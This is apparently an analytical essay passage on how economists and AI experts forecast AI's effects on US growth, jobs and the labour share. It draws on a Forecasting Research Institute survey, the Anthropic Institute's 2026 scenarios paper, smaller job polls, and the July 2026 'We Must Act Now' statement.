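| Rapid | Most mental and physical tasks better than people; years of research in months or days | 14.0% |

Economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined chance of 61%, and AI experts gave it 62%, so in these broad terms the two groups hardly differ on how capable AI will become. Economists differ more among themselves. A quarter put the chance of rapid progress at 6.7% or less, and another quarter at 20% or more.

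### Fast AI progress, ordinary growth

The table gives economists' median forecasts for the United States. The "overall" columns show all-things-considered forecasts, and the "rapid" columns show forecasts conditional on rapid AI progress.

| | Recent level | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
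| Growth of total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults who have a job or are looking for one | 62.6% | 61% | 59% | 58% | 55% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest 10% | 71% | 73% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Median household income | $81,000 | $84,000 | $87,000 | $93,000 | $100,000 |

The overall growth forecast is low mainly because economists expect little extra growth even from rapid AI progress. They forecast annual growth to 2030 of 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighted by the probability they gave each scenario, these figures average about 2.5%. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 100% would add less than one percentage point to that average. If economists had expected explosive growth of 30% in the rapid scenario, the same probabilities would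 give an average of about 6%.

Slow adoption is part of the economists' reasoning. Even if AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects people to use generative AI in only 24% of working hours in 2030. The forecast for 2050 is 62%, but with growth of only 3.5%. By then, AI that outperforms people at most tasks would have existed for twenty years, so slow adoption can't fully explain the low growth forecast.

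In their written answers, economists also mentioned an ageing population, less immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought social unrest or large numbers of people leaving work would reduce output. Others pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth, but this is a weak argument because the technology is also unprecedented.

Some respondents may not have fully thought through the rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms every paralegal, clerical worker and freelance programmer. The median economist still expects white-collar jobs to remain about a fifth of the workforce until 2050, the same as today, while superforecasters expect a fall to 16%. The survey also displayed past data prominently beside its questions, which the organisers acknowledge may have pulled forecasts towards past trends.

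Even so, these economists' forecast of 2.5% growth a year to 2030 is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that the organisers compared it with, most of which are close to 2%. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect the economy to be 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast, and about 10 million fewer Americans to be in the labour force because of AI. Unemployment would still be only 6%, because people who have stopped looking for work don't count as unemployed.

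Economists are also much less certain than the medians suggest. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, their typical 80% ranges for 2050, assuming rapid AI progress, are 1% to 7% for growth and 45.5% to 61% for the share of adults in the labour force. The typical economist therefore sees about a one in ten chance that, in this scenario, more than half of American adults would neither have a job nor be looking for one.

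The forecast for the labour share may already be too high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of the share had fallen to 52.8% by the second quarter of 2026, below the median economist's forecast for 2030. The comparison is rough, though, because the survey's starting figure of 55.5% suggests that it may use a different series.

### Where AI experts differ

AI experts forecast the same overall growth as economists to 2030, and 3.0% a year by 2050. The gap between the two groups widens if AI progress is rapid. In that case, AI experts expect growth of 5.3% in 2050, a labour share of 40% and unemployment of 8%. They expect AI to create more wealth than economists forecast but ordinary households to get less of it, with a median household income of $95,000, which is $5,000 below the economists' forecast.

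Even 5.3% is far below what some industry leaders predict. The organisers chose research and engineering staff at random within AI companies, and nearly half of the AI expert group worked in policy. The group's answers suggest that the boldest public forecasts are not typical even among people who work on AI.

Economists and the public differed most over policy. About 72% of economists supported paying for displaced workers to retrain, but 14% supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public. A universal basic income had the support of 37% of economists and 48% of the public.

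Most of these economists expect people's work to remain valuable somewhere else in the economy, in which case retraining makes sense. Korinek doubts this. In *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (Oman Observer, 2026, reprinted from *The New York Times*), he warned that the safety net was built for temporary shocks and that the shock from AI might be permanent.

### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

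Published forecasts are much further apart than the survey's medians. Cunningham (2025) collected them in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, along with each forecaster's expectations for jobs, computing power and the labour share. Goldman Sachs economists predicted in March 2023 that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Two months later, Martin Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek suggested 2.8 points. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the range of forecasts for the next decade at 0.1 to 30 points.

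The highest growth forecasts come mostly from people in or near the AI industry. Moll and Imas cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that economic growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade.

Cunningham concluded that the disagreement was "about the AI, not about the economics". In his view, forecasters mostly agree on what very capable AI would do to the economy but disagree on how fast AI will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute reached the opposite conclusion by splitting the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into parts:

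- about 84% is each economist's own uncertainty
- about 16% is disagreement about growth within a given AI scenario
- 0.3% is disagreement about how likely the scenarios are.

That last figure has to be tiny in a group whose forecasts barely depend on the scenario. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 3.3% with rapid progress and 2.3% without it. If one gives rapid progress a 5% chance and the other 25%, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.2 points. If both instead expected 30% growth with rapid progress, their forecasts would differ by 5.5 points.

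The result is convincing evidence about why economists disagree with one another, but much weaker evidence about why they disagree with Aschenbrenner. The organisers accept that their rapid scenario may fall short of what the boldest forecasters have in mind. An economist imagining AI that only just outperforms people and an engineer imagining AI that keeps improving itself could both choose "rapid", and their disagreement about AI would then look like a disagreement about economics.

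Answers from a separate panel of experts in February 2026 support the institute's view. The panel's members thought rapid AI progress was more likely than the survey's respondents did, but they made similar economic forecasts. If disagreement about AI progress were the main issue, the panel's growth forecasts should have been higher.

Talking to one another doesn't seem to bring economists and technologists closer together. In August 2026 the magazine *Asterisk* wrote about a study that paid members of both groups to find common ground, but their views stayed apart.

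### Smaller polls about jobs

Shorter polls in 2026 found economists divided about employment. In June *The Wall Street Journal* asked 16 leading economists whether AI would create or destroy jobs. According to a summary on beSpacific, half expected no net change and five expected a net loss, which leaves at most three who expected a net gain. The University of Chicago's Clark Center polled its panel of economists in May and also found them rather unsure, according to Chicago Booth's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market*.

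The job-search company Indeed surveyed its own panel of economists in mid-2026. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that 52% expected AI to be at least a mild drag on American employment over the next year, while 35% expected a net gain. Yet on average the panel forecast that unemployment would rise only from 4.29% to 4.38% by June 2027. Most of those who expected a drag evidently thought it would be too small, or too well offset elsewhere, to show in the national figures.

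None of these polls asked about full automation. A net loss of jobs could mean 50,000 or 50 million, so the answers are a poor guide to what economists think of transformative AI.

### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Korinek, Chad Jones and three colleagues released in September 2026, offers a way to make such disagreements more precise. It lets readers choose assumptions about AI and calculate what follows for the American economy up to the start of 2030, rather than asking economists what they expect.

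The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. It notes that the views are the authors' own. They used Anthropic's model Claude as a research and writing assistant.

The calculation starts with two shares. If AI could do half of all tasks by 2030, and people used it for 60% of those, AI would be involved in 30% of all tasks. The next step is roughly

productivity gain = labour share × share of tasks done with AI × gain per task.

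In the extreme scenario, AI more than doubles productivity in the tasks it affects, a gain of 0.8 on a logarithmic scale. With a labour share of 60%, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 14.4%, close to the full model's 13.4%. GDP rises by much more, 32%, mainly because firms respond by investing, which leaves the stock of machines, buildings and software 56% larger than it would be without AI.

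The scenarios also differ in what happens to workers. In the modest scenario, half of AI's work helps a person and half replaces one, and one new task for people appears for every two that AI takes over. In the extreme scenario, AI does 90% of its work alone, no new tasks for people appear, and displaced office workers find it harder to move into other occupations. The table shows results at the start of 2030, except for average growth, which is calculated from the paper's GDP levels.

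| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
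| Pay in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

Economists in the survey forecast average growth of 2.5% overall, close to the modest scenario, and 3.3% if AI progress is rapid, a little below the substantial one. The extreme scenario is outside their usual range. Even with rapid AI progress, the median economist sees only a one-in-ten chance that growth to 2030 will average more than 5.5%.

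The large pay rise outside cognitive work depends on Korinek and colleagues' assumption that robotics does not advance rapidly. Electricians and carers therefore become scarce compared with everything AI makes plentiful. Capable robots would remove much of that advantage, which is one reason the scenarios stop in 2030.

In the extreme scenario, owners of capital receive nearly all the extra income. Keeping cognitive workers' income at the level it would have reached without AI would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20% better off. But Korinek and colleagues point out that governments have never made transfers of that size in response to a new technology.

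### How firm are the scenario figures?

Some of the results depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well, such as how quickly firms can add capital like data centres and power stations. If firms find it hard to add capital, the extreme scenario raises GDP by 21% and lowers average pay by 9% compared with no AI. If they can add as much as they like at the usual return, GDP rises by 43% and average pay by 30%.

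Whether cognitive workers lose mainly pay or jobs depends on how quickly wages adjust. If pay adjusts immediately, it falls 42% below what it would have been without AI, but only 2.6% of these workers are unemployed. If pay is very slow to fall, 24% are unemployed, while those who keep their jobs earn slightly more than they would have without AI.

AI's effects could be larger than in the extreme scenario. The model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so it can't produce the explosive growth that Korinek found with Davidson and Halperin in the same year. In the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6%. The model also leaves out the further job losses that could follow if unemployed people spend less.

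Anthropic has a financial interest in how powerful AI is thought to be, and several of the scenarios' starting figures come from records of how people use Claude. Claude conversations had suggested that AI makes people about five times as productive at a task, but the scenarios begin with more cautious gains of 35–57%, in line with field trials and evidence from leading firms.

According to the paper, none of the three scenarios can be ruled out yet. They diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the muted effects visible in 2026 are compatible with all three.

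The paper also includes an August 2026 survey that asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. About 39% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level scientific discovery by then, while 40% said it never would be. Using the responses of the 3,259 people who answered every question, the model projects GDP 8.6% above its path without AI, or average growth of about 3.7% a year.

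When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public directly for a growth forecast, the median answer was 2.4%. The surveys asked different people months apart, so opinion may have changed in between. But the gap also suggests that people may not have worked out what their beliefs about AI imply for growth, or may expect obstacles that the model leaves out. The same may be true of economists who expect AI to outperform people at most tasks but growth to stay near 3%.

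### What "We Must Act Now" commits its signers to

Two months before Anthropic's scenarios appeared, economists had taken a public position on the subject. Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham organised the statement, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab released on 13 July 2026. It is four sentences long:

- AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years".
- This "could" transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster.
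- It could cost many people their jobs, but it could also make people much better off.
- The profession, governments and the technology industry "must act now" to study what transformative AI would do to the economy, and to set up rules and institutions that steer it towards complementing people.

More than 200 people signed at first, including sixteen Nobel laureates, and the total was close to 2,000 two days later, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The Decoder names Daron Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke among the laureates. Other signers included the free-market economist Tyler Cowen and Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under President Biden. Executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSAT (2026).

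The organisers won such broad support by keeping the text "tight and vague", in the words of Axios. The statement's ten-year timeframe applies only to how powerful AI may become. The statement gives no date or probability for the economic transformation, so someone who thought the chance was one in fifty, or who expected growth of 2.5%, could sign honestly. Silicon Canals notes that the signers don't claim mass unemployment is certain.

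Acemoglu's signature shows that an economist could accept the word "may" without expecting large economic gains from AI. Only a month earlier, he had again forecast a very small productivity gain. The Logic points out that he signed alongside Chad Jones, who thinks AI could greatly speed up growth. Acemoglu's reason for signing had little to do with growth. He argued on X that pursuing artificial general intelligence was in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work, so steering AI towards helping them had to come first.

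The signatures are therefore evidence mainly of what economists think is possible, and almost no evidence of what they expect. Opinion about what is possible has clearly moved since 2015, when Nordhaus felt he had to warn readers that his pages on AI would read like science fiction. In 2026, sixteen laureates signed a statement that AI could bring a change larger than the Industrial Revolution.

The largest request in the statement is in its last sentence. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, ridiculed the idea that policymakers should steer AI "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad nobody had steered the steam engine and thought that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it.

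Cochrane's objection applies to some of the statement's recommendations. Studying the economics of transformative AI costs little and is worthwhile even if a transformation is unlikely, just as it is worth insuring a house against an unlikely fire. Steering the technology could do a lot of harm if it delays new medicines or higher incomes, so justifying it requires either a higher probability of transformation or a better idea of which measures work. The statement doesn't propose specific measures, so it leaves Cochrane's question open, and people who would disagree about any actual law could sign it. Korinek's business school, UVA Darden (2026), called the statement one contribution to an unsettled debate.

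### How many economists take the subject seriously?

In April 2026 a critic from outside the profession guessed that fewer than a dozen economists took transformative AI seriously. He largely blamed Acemoglu's low estimate, which he thought had discouraged others from working on the subject. Several people replied that the number was far too small, and one pointed to the Dallas Fed's chart. Another agreed that it was too small but thought the subject was still a niche. Another reply was that Acemoglu's paper reflected economists' existing lack of interest, because many had dismissed the threat to jobs long before he wrote it.

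The guess is too low even if taking the subject seriously means publishing a formal model in which machines take over all or nearly all essential work. At least thirteen economists have done that: Nordhaus, Aghion, Ben Jones, Chad Jones, Tonetti, Korinek, Trammell, Restrepo, Halperin, Lockwood, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka. If it means giving very capable AI a probability worth planning for, most of the 69 economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey qualify, since three quarters of them gave rapid progress a chance of at least 6.7%.

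The critic is closer to the truth if he means economists who expect a transformation and work mainly on it. The Oman Observer describes Korinek as an outlier because he is willing to consider AI that outperforms people at every task. Korinek said many colleagues avoid such discussions, which he found emotionally understandable but a bad idea in practice.

More economists have begun to worry about near-term effects. Alex Imas was sceptical when ChatGPT appeared in 2022. He changed his mind in late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could reason through a problem step by step. He began to think AI might matter at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. Others changed their minds in early 2026, after using AI agents. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, for example, found she no longer needed students for basic research.

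Most of these economists still saw little sign of AI in employment figures. Martha Gimbel of Yale's Budget Lab thought the debate focused too much on what the technology can do, citing hospitals that kept paper records for decades after they could have replaced them.

joelbkr, a colleague of Cunningham's, thinks that public statements understate how many economists are worried. In *Economists, mobilize*, he writes that academic economics is "dropping the ball" on AI and that some tenured professors in top-ten departments privately agree. He urges them to speak up even if colleagues think they are cranks, because each one who does makes it easier for the next. The essay also reports Cunningham's view that AI has a better than 10% chance of outperforming people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years, and that economists should respond as urgently as they did to the Second World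 War or Covid.

The rapid growth in signatures to the July statement fits the idea that economists had been waiting for others to go first. But many of the signers aren't economists, and signing is easy once sixteen laureates have done so. Forecasts made with little risk to reputation are a better test of economists' views. The Forecasting Research Institute published economists' forecasts only as group results and anonymous comments. They gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance, yet the median economist expected such progress to raise growth by less than one percentage point by 2030.
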